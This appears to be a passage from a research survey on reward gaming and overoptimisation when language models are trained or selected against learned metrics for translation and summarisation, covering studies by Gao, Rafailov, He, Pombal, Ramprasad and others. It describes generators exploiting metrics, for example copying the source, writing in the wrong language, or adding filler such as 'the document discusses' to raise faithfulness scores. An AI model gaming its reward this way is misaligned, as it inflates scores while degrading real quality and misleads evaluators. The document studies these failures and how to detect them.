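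Testing a metric on held-out data does not reveal an accidental correlation, because the correlation holds there too. In the experiment with random grids, about 0.1% of the rated invalid grids had no repeat in the last row. If the metric had accepted all of them, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.05 percentage points, since half of the grids were valid. But 90% of the invalid grids that the generator wrote had no repeat there, so the accuracy measured on the rated grids did not apply to the generator's outputs.

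If a kind of output is missing from the ratings, it is also missing from the held-out set, so the metric's errors on it don't lower held-out accuracy. Accuracy also could not have predicted the differences between these experiments. The classifiers with 96.5%, 99.3% and 99.9% accuracy all led to generators that mostly wrote invalid grids.

Trying to fix a flaw in a metric may barely change its correlation with human judgments, the usual test of a metric. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples in which they had corrupted a number or a name and lowered the rating. When they lowered the ratings by the largest of three amounts, translations chosen with the retrained metric had fewer wrong numbers than those chosen with the original, though still more than translations from beam search. The retrained metric's correlation with human judgments of whole systems stayed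 within 0.006 of the original's, so a developer who compared only this correlation would have had no reason to prefer the version that is safer to optimise.

### How common is reward gaming?

Pang and colleagues say they show only that reward gaming can happen, and they leave open how easily it arises in practice. A theoretical result they cite makes this possibility unsurprising. Roughly, unless the proxy reward or the true reward is trivial, the two will always rank some pair of possible generators in opposite orders. A developer needs to know whether ordinary training moves towards the generator that the true reward ranks lower.

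In the original *AgreeSum* experiments, Pang, Lelkes and colleagues found that an entailment reward alone produced badly degenerated summaries. They added a second network that learned to distinguish generated summaries from human ones, trained the summariser to fool it, and alternated this with ordinary training on reference summaries. Human raters judged that the articles supported 66.0% of the resulting summaries, compared with 54.0% for the best other abstractive system. They rated 96% of the summaries as well written.

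But the classifier could do little more to improve the summaries after that. When the researchers used a larger version of the classifier to choose among the trained summariser's eight best candidates, the classifier's own measure of support rose from 62.8% to 68.2%. Support as judged by humans went from 66.0% to 63.3%, a fall small enough to be chance. For two summarisers that had not trained on the entailment reward, the same selection raised human-judged support by about nine points. The classifier could still improve their summaries because training had not already removed the errors it could detect.

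Another objection is that Pang and colleagues used small models. Their translation models had about 40 and 83 million parameters and their summariser about 400 million, while current translation systems often have several billion. A larger generator starts with better outputs, and a larger metric may be harder to fool. But Pang and colleagues cite simulations of traffic control and other tasks in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively and achieved less of what the designers wanted.

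Recent experiments with larger models have found similar failures. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to translate between many languages, using a reward based on MetricX, a leading quality-estimation metric with scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). MetricX gave −2.05 to a Chinese translation that added a claim that athletes need not worry about safety, and −3.08 to an output that reworded the English source in English.

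Training on a metric that scores only how well the output preserves the source's meaning led the generator to copy the source sentence for some language pairs. An exact copy preserves the meaning perfectly, and the metric does not separately check that the output is in another language. Liu and colleagues therefore added checks on the output's language and on whether its words correspond to those of the source. Combining rewards does not always prevent such exploitation. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), ordinary GRPO with a Llama model improved one reward at the expense of BLEURT because the other reward's scores varied more.

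These results answer the objection about size, because gaming occurred despite billions of parameters and a strong recent metric. They do not show how often gaming occurs. Liu and colleagues worked with many languages that have little training data, where both the generator and the metric are weakest, so gaming may be rarer for well-resourced languages such as German.

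## How far can a learned metric be optimised before quality falls?

Training against a flawed metric often improves the text at first and harms it later. Researchers use the term "overoptimisation" for the later stage, when the metric's score keeps rising while quality falls. To find where it begins, they compare outputs at several strengths of optimisation. This requires a way to measure that strength and a way to judge quality other than the metric being optimised.

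### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The simplest measure of optimisation is the number of training steps, but steps differ in size. He et al. used a learning rate ten times as high for one of their two translation models, so the same number of steps did not mean the same amount of optimisation for both.

KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved from its starting model, regardless of the number of training steps. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 nats means that each token is on average e^(18/48) ≈ 1.5 times as probable as it was under the starting model. At 250 nats, the factor is about 180.

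For best-of-*n*, the dose is *n*, and the divergence formula given in the first section follows from a short calculation. Let *u* be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* outputs, its probability density is *nu*^(*n*−1), so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

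This is an upper limit, because ties between outputs make the true value smaller. For *n* = 2048, the limit is 6.6 nats. Reaching 18 nats would take about 180 million samples per summary.

KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not different methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that a generator can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without any optimisation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same metric score. Similarly, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human judges found summaries from PPO and best-of-*n* to be of similar quality at the same average reward, although the PPO generator had diverged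 further.

### Human ratings of summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested an early learned metric at only one level of optimisation. The metric was trained on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. It takes the article and the summary as input, with no reference summary, and is trained to give the better-rated of two summaries the higher score. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1.

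They then trained the same summariser twice, once with this metric as the reward and once with ROUGE-L. Three readers compared the results for 20 articles. The version trained on the learned metric was rated higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version for 15%, even though ROUGE-1 was lower with the learned metric (39.2 against 40.9). This comparison isolates the effect of the reward, which many later studies fail to do. But the summariser had little opportunity to exploit the metric, because the reward trained only the part that selects sentences from the article, and the selection had to stop once the summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference.

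*Learning to summarize from human feedback* varied how strongly summaries were optimised against a learned reward model and had people judge the results. It used Reddit posts and summaries of up to 48 tokens. Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to say, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. In one check, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons and included summaries from generators trained on earlier reward models, so the rated texts partly reflected the changes caused by training.

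The experiment on optimisation strength used generators trained against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, with different KL coefficients β. The KL divergence was very sensitive to β. Three of the generators, trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. Labellers compared each generator's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

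At about 250 nats, the summaries were barely English. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and end with a plea, though they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

The pleas may come from a bias in the reward model. Many of the posts ask for advice, and a good summary of such a post often ends with a question. The researchers tested the final reward models on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only a quarter of the time.

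The final generators, trained with newer reward models, stopped at 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter version and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Labellers preferred the smaller generator's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a generator ten times its size trained without reinforcement learning. Optimising as far as 18 nats can therefore help if the reward model is good enough. However, labellers preferred the summaries partly because they were longer. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the larger generator's summaries by about 5 points, to 65%.

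The researchers also measured how often different metrics agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same generator was better. Random guessing would agree with the labeller 50% of the time.

| Summaries from | Another labeller (%) | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model (%) | ROUGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter generator, no reward | 68.6 | 70.8 | 57.7 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter generator, no reward | 70.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
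| 6.7-billion-parameter generator, after reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 62.3 | 49.9 |

The reward model became less accurate on the optimised summaries, but the labellers also agreed less with one another, probably because the summaries in each pair were more alike. At this level of optimisation, ROUGE did no better than chance. The reward model was still about as reliable as a second labeller, though the figure for labellers in the last row has a standard error of 6 points.

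Best-of-*n* gave the same ranking of the metrics. The researchers used ROUGE and each of three learned reward models to select from up to 2,048 summaries, and labellers judged the selections. With ROUGE, quality peaked after less optimisation and at a much lower level than with the learned models.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Collecting human ratings at many levels of optimisation is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used the smaller models as the metrics to optimise and the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the measure of quality.

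With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and *R* as the gain in the judge's score since the start, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the KL coefficient. In both formulas, the α term represents the improvement and the β term the growing loss. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

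The formulas imply that the peak is fairly flat. If reinforcement learning reaches its best result at a divergence of 20 nats, it would still keep 92% of the gain at 40 nats and lose all of it only at 20e² ≈ 148 nats. For best-of-*n*, doubling the divergence at the peak would keep 83% of the gain, and quadrupling it would remove all of it. A developer who can find the peak only roughly would therefore lose little, if quality changes as smoothly as the formulas assume.

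Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still held. This is good evidence for the curve's shape in their set-up. Metrics trained on more comparisons gave better results, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

The fall in quality also says something about the metric's errors. If the metric's score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed a normal distribution, the expected true gain would be a fixed share of the gain in score:

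$$\text{true gain} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If true quality and the metric's error had equal variances, half of every gain in the metric would be real, and more optimisation would never lower quality. Quality does eventually fall, so simple noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

A developer of summarisers cannot use these curves to decide when to stop optimising, because the generators answered general instructions and no person judged the outputs. The judge and the metrics were also built on the same type of language model, so outputs that exploited a shared fault would have been scored as improvements. The human ratings of Reddit summaries support the general shape, a rise followed by a fall, but do not confirm the exact formulas.

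### Preference learning without a separate metric

DPO has no separate metric to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this on the same collection of Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the references.

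With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter generators did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as they moved further from their starting model. Even one full pass through the data was therefore too much training for most of them. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. The 1-billion-parameter generators moved furthest from their starting model and began to decline almost at once.

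Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which constrains the model too little. The loss depends only on how much more the preferred summary's probability has risen than the rejected one's. Training can therefore lower it while making both summaries less probable, which shifts probability to texts that nobody has compared.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence, which is the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the data show a peak but do not show which formula is better. The decline remained after a correction for length, so the generators were not simply learning to write longer summaries.

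*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes performance that rises and then falls as common among direct alignment methods such as DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests a modified version of DPO, trained for two passes over the Reddit posts. With a weak constraint, this version stayed at a much lower divergence than the alternatives, and its scores did not decline. However, the scores came from a reward model, so this result has the same limitation as Gao and colleagues' curves.

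### Quality-estimation rewards in translation

In translation, overoptimisation can be much more abrupt. He et al. tested for it in 12 settings, combining three quality-estimation metrics, two generators and two groups of languages. The generators were the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, a general language model, and the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB. The high-resource group paired English with German and Chinese, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. Each generator learned all four translation directions in a group at once.

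Training followed the RAFT cycle, which keeps the best-scored of eight translations. This can go wrong when a metric scores a bad translation above a correct one, as COMET-QE-DA, one of the three metrics, did for a short Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. It gave a correct English translation 2.84, a German version 4.58, and a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, 5.60.

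If the metric always prefers such errors, selection spreads them quickly. If 1% of translations contain the error, at least one of eight samples will have it about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸), and RAFT will select that sample. If the generator learned to reproduce the error at this rate, RAFT would select it 47% of the time in the next round and 99% in the one after. Real training is slower because a generator does not fully adopt the selected outputs in one round. But the calculation shows why an error can remain rare for a long time and then take over, as He and colleagues observed with translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language.

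The paper plots training curves for four settings that used COMET-QE-DA as the reward. In three, the reward rose while BLEURT, the paper's main measure of quality, fell. In two of these, BLEURT improved before it fell, so an early version of the generator was usable. In the third, it fell from the beginning.

To remedy this, they used a penalty that excluded a translation from selection if a program identified it as being in the wrong language, or if the ratio of its length to the source's was outside a set range. The range covered only half of the human translations in the training data, so the penalty must have excluded many good translations too. The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test sets, without and with the penalty.

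| Generator and languages | Before | COMET-QE-DA: without / with | COMET-QE-MQM: without / with | UniTE-MUP: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| Llama-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

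Without the penalty, eight of the 12 settings ended above their starting score, some by a wide margin, but the low-resource NLLB generator ended far below its starting score with all three metrics. With the penalty, 11 of the 12 settings improved.

COMET would not have revealed the worst failure with COMET-QE-DA. While BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. The scores for each direction, before and after training without the penalty, explain how:

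| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

COMET's average rose because its score for Czech to Ukrainian rose, although the other two scores for that pair fell sharply. He and colleagues read the outputs and found many in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and the COMET-based reward are both vulnerable to this error. The fall in chrF matters because chrF is a fixed formula and cannot have the same learned flaw.

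Professional translators compared Llama-2's translations between English and Chinese from before and after training with the penalty. They judged the later translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Both figures include ties, so they don't measure how often the later translations were better. The translators did not see any output from training without the penalty or from the low-resource group. Their judgements therefore support the moderate gains for Llama-2, but the evidence for the collapse comes from automatic scores and the researchers' own reading of the output.

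### What moves the turning point

The language pair alone can determine whether quality improves or collapses. In the low-resource NLLB run, English to Ukrainian improved while the other three directions failed, although all four used the same generator, metric and number of steps.

No metric was safest for every model and language group. Without the penalty, COMET-QE-MQM gave better results than COMET-QE-DA for NLLB in both language groups, but a much smaller gain for Llama-2 in the low-resource group (to 61.5, compared with 69.6 for COMET-QE-DA). Developers therefore have to measure a metric's turning point with the generator and languages they intend to use.

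The starting model seems to matter too, since NLLB ended below its starting score in four of six settings and Llama-2 never did. But He and colleagues trained NLLB for 20 rounds, compared with 10 for Llama-2, and at a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that NLLB's architecture is more fragile.

The evidence on generator size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that quality peaked at almost the same divergence for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found that it declined much sooner for small generators. The results likely differ because Gao and colleagues used the same metric for both generators. Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO, which uses the generator's own probabilities as the metric, so a smaller generator is also a less accurate metric.

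A KL penalty mainly determines where training stops. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the judge's score at any given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can also be too strong. Roit and colleagues got better summaries with a weaker penalty, which suggests that their stronger one had stopped the generator before its summaries reached their best quality.

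The penalty for wrong length or language instead changes which outputs earn a reward. In one setting, the metric's average score fell during training while BLEURT rose. Such a penalty can allow the metric to be optimised further before quality falls, but only if the penalty detects the errors that would otherwise stop quality improving. It does not detect an invented detail in a translation of normal length, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data.

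## How can a real gain be told from an inflated score?

The reward rose in the runs that improved the text, but it also rose in the runs that produced universal translations, invalid Sudoku grids and pleading Reddit summaries. A higher score on the metric used as the reward therefore shows only that the optimisation worked. Researchers usually add a second metric that was not used in training, but learned metrics often share rating data and pretrained models, so they often share flaws too.

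Suppose a metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with a second metric, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with equal variances. If selection on the first metric raises its score by 3 points, on average only 1 of those points is real quality. The second metric rises by 2 points because its score also includes the shared error. A metric whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would rise by 1 point, the same as the real gain.

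### Interference through filtering and decoding

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. The interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, and indirect if the metric influences the generator's parameters. The researchers tested one case of each on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

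A metric may also inflate scores indirectly, when it is used to select the training data for a model it later evaluates. In one test of this, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on each of four sets of 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One set was chosen at random, and the others were the pairs that CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored highest. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. In the other three translation directions, however, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored highest on all three metrics. CometKiwi may have picked better data, so the evidence that filtering inflates scores is weak.

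In the direct case, Pombal and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which keeps the candidate that best matches the others according to a metric. Amrhein and Sennrich had used the same method to search for flaws in COMET. Pombal and colleagues chose among 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

| Metric used for selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
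|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy output) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 |

Selection with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite, when two ordinary systems differ by this much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. That estimate is probably too high here, because both word-overlap metrics fell by more than 3 points and BLEURT fell slightly.

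Language-model judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Scores for individual translations link the inflation to COMET selection. Pombal and colleagues first compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, without any selection. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the translations. When they compared the smaller model's output with and without COMET selection, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET rose but chrF did not. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

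Selection with BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on COMET, even though COMET was not used in the selection. COMET fell by only 0.16 points while chrF fell by more than 4. The usual relation between the two metrics would predict a much larger drop in COMET. Someone checking a BLEURT-selected system with COMET would therefore conclude that it had lost almost no quality.

Human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition confirmed the distortion. For English to Chinese, COMET overstated the quality of Tower-v2 with COMET selection, compared with human ratings of the same translations. Automatic metrics ranked this system first in all 11 of the competition's language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in every pair.

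### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues' correction, MINTADJUST, estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if nobody had used COMET to select it. They score translations from a system built without COMET selection using COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. This prediction replaces the actual COMET score in the evaluation. For example, if translations from that system with a certain combination of the other scores average 85 on COMET, a COMET-selected translation with the same combination is assigned about 85, even if its actual COMET score is 89.

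The method needs no human ratings, but three of its four inputs are neural metrics whose scores the selection may also have inflated. Pombal and colleagues hope that using several metrics will reduce the effect of each one's bias.

They tested it on the 2024 WMT data with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence of a metric's rankings with that of human rankings. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value from the human ratings, *p_h*, and one from the metric, *p_m*. The pair scores 1 − |*p_h* − *p_m*|, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 give 0.72. The table shows the average score over all pairs that include the COMET-selected system, and over the pairs that compare it with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. AutoRank is the competition organisers' method of combining metrics, applied here to the same four inputs.

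| Score | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST beats AutoRank, but uncorrected COMET does almost as well, so the correction contributes little. Among the strong systems, it adds 0.007, about three fifths of which comes from one language pair, Japanese to Chinese. In six of the 11 pairs, it changes nothing. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866 over all pairs, compared with 0.834 for AutoRank with the same metrics. But Pombal and colleagues compared many versions on the same data, so the best one needs to be tested on another competition.

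Because chrF makes different errors from neural metrics, it can expose inflated scores, but it is too inaccurate to replace those metrics.

### From selection to reinforcement learning

Pombal et al. did not test reinforcement learning, but they would count it as indirect interference, which they expect to be weaker than direct interference. However, filtering is a poor guide to the effects of reinforcement learning, because filtering applies the metric once, to existing text. Reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly to the generator's own outputs, which can become very unusual. For instance, He et al. saw COMET scores rise while BLEURT scores collapsed. MINTADJUST could also fail on such outputs, because it learns from ordinary translations.

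*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) allows a direct comparison of selection with reinforcement learning. Tan, Mitani and colleagues used CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then evaluated the chosen translations with other metrics. They also reproduced MT-R1-Zero, which trains Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models from English to Chinese; MetricX scores closer to 0 are better.

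| Method | BLEU | chrF++ | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 35.2 | 29.7 | −3.10 | 73.62 |
| Best of 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | −2.52 | 77.00 |
| Best of 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | −2.31 | 79.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.8 | 24.0 | −2.43 | 78.01 |

On the two neural metrics, the trained model scores about as well as selection. On BLEU, it scores more than 7 points below the untrained model, whereas selection left BLEU almost unchanged. The trained model may paraphrase more, or it may have learned to exploit the reward. Nobody rated its translations, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

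Four bilingual annotators scored the selected English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, using 50 text segments for each model size. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

| Parameters (billions) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection helped at every model size, according to both the annotators and the neural metrics. BLEU and chrF++, averaged over six well-resourced language pairs, rose until about 16 to 32 samples and then fell slightly. The annotators rated outputs only at the smallest and largest sample counts, so we can't tell from their scores whether quality peaked in between. Tan and colleagues also say that small models with selection consistently beat larger ones without it, which is too strong. The 3-billion-parameter model with selection scored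 below the 32-billion-parameter model without it, and the 14-billion-parameter model with selection beat the 32-billion-parameter one by only 0.4 points.

For English to Icelandic, which these models handle badly, the word-overlap metrics were better than the neural metrics for detecting inflated scores. All the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of samples, but chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. In one example, the single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 256 samples contained a long passage in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. By the best-of-*n* formula, choosing the best of 1,024 samples gives a divergence of at most 5.9 nats, so even mild optimisation can find a serious flaw in a metric.

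### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The 2025 WMT competition compared automatic and human rankings on a larger scale, with 60 systems and 16 human-rated language pairs. Before the human ratings were ready, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that metrics might favour systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their outputs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the full results.

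The most relevant entry is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Its reward combined scores from the largest version of xCOMET and from the language model DeepSeek V3, which was given a standard scoring prompt called GEMBA. For most language pairs, the organisers' automatic ranking combined scores from a smaller xCOMET, CometKiwi, MetricX and two language models other than DeepSeek V3 that were also given a GEMBA prompt. All of these except MetricX were closely related to the reward.

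Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 pairs. In the human ranking, it shared first place for only two of them, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table gives some results for translation from English, with average human scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A range of places means the ratings could not separate the systems clearly. The table includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, for comparison.

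| Target language | Automatic place | Human place | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |

Kocmi and colleagues say the reward may explain the discrepancy, and they saw similar shifts for other systems, some of which used metrics in training or selection. But this use of metrics cannot be the whole explanation. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, which was not part of the reward, yet Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first there and sixth in the human evaluation. For Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error quality-estimation metrics would probably miss. One commercial online service averaged 1.7 for Egyptian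 Arabic, so metrics can overrate a system whether or not it was trained on them.

An inflated rank also doesn't mean that the training did harm. For 10 language pairs, human raters still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first among openly released systems with at most 20 billion parameters. They did not see a version from before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much real quality the training added.

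Inflated scores can determine which systems people judge. WMT's organisers could afford human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair, and they chose these by automatic ranking. People may therefore never rate a good system that the metrics underrate. The 2026 results are not out yet because the conference is scheduled for 28–29 October (WMT, 2026).

### Harmless edits and faithfulness scores

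The studies discussed here include no such annual competition for summarisation, but a simple way to test its metrics is to edit a summary and see how the score changes. *GO FIGURE*, a 2020 proposal for testing factuality metrics, required a metric's score to track the number of factual errors. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, also tested whether scores stay the same when an edit leaves the facts unchanged.

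One study tested six metrics: QuestEval, which uses question answering; SummaC, which uses entailment; three models trained to check facts (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck); and GPT-4o-mini with a scoring prompt. It started with summaries that contained an error, each paired with a version that a human had minimally corrected. GPT-4 then paraphrased, simplified or reworded the faulty summaries, keeping their meaning the same as far as possible.

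A good metric should give a faulty summary a higher score when its error is corrected and the same score when it is reworded without changing the meaning. QuestEval's scores hardly changed when errors were corrected. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewording introduced a negation but kept the meaning. For every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, adding a random sentence from the source raised a faulty summary's score about as much as correcting the error did, or more.

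Averaging over sentences could produce this last effect. If a summary consists of one false sentence that scores 0.2, adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.6, although the false claim is still there. The longer summary would mislead a reader just as much as the shorter one, even though it is arguably more accurate per sentence.

A clearer test is to add words with no content. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and found the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary entails the document's information. Adding either text to a summary raised its SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. Replacing the summary with the phrase alone raised the scores by more than 0.2. In one example, chosen because the increase was large,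 adding the sentence to a claim about a games console's release date raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

These gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from small models and those from GPT-4 or Gemini. This weakens the evidence from studies that rely on such metrics, such as Ye and colleagues' study, which measured improvement with AlignScore. A change in style could account for part of a gain on that metric, though nothing suggests that their generators added filler.

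Ramprasad and Wallace edited summaries and did not train a generator. But the phrase they added came from existing summaries, so a generator would only have to write it more often, not invent it. GPT-4o-mini barely responded to these additions, which makes it the safest of the six. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries when the source was accurate. Training a generator with it as the reward could also find weaknesses that a test with a few fixed phrases would miss.

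### What a sound study would include

The most important test is a blind human comparison between two versions of the same generator, one trained on the new reward and the other trained for just as long on a rival reward. Pasunuru and Bansal did not ask readers to compare outputs trained on the new rewards with outputs trained on plain ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, but for only 20 articles. If people prefer the better version in 60% of the pairs that are not ties, a study needs about 200 such pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. If they prefer it in 55%, the study needs about 780.

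Human ratings need checking too. At WMT 2025, the correlation between annotators' ratings of the same translations was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. For Serbian, some annotators marked every word as wrong because the text used the Latin alphabet, while others took off only a few points. A study should have several people judge each item, tell them how to treat such cases and report how well they agree. The judges should also see the source, not only a reference.

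An unrelated metric is useful mainly for choosing which outputs people should read, as Shu and colleagues did with translations on which BLEURT and BLEU disagreed. Such disagreements were common at WMT 2025, where two metrics' rankings of the same output differed by at least 60% of the field for 24% of the translated paragraphs.

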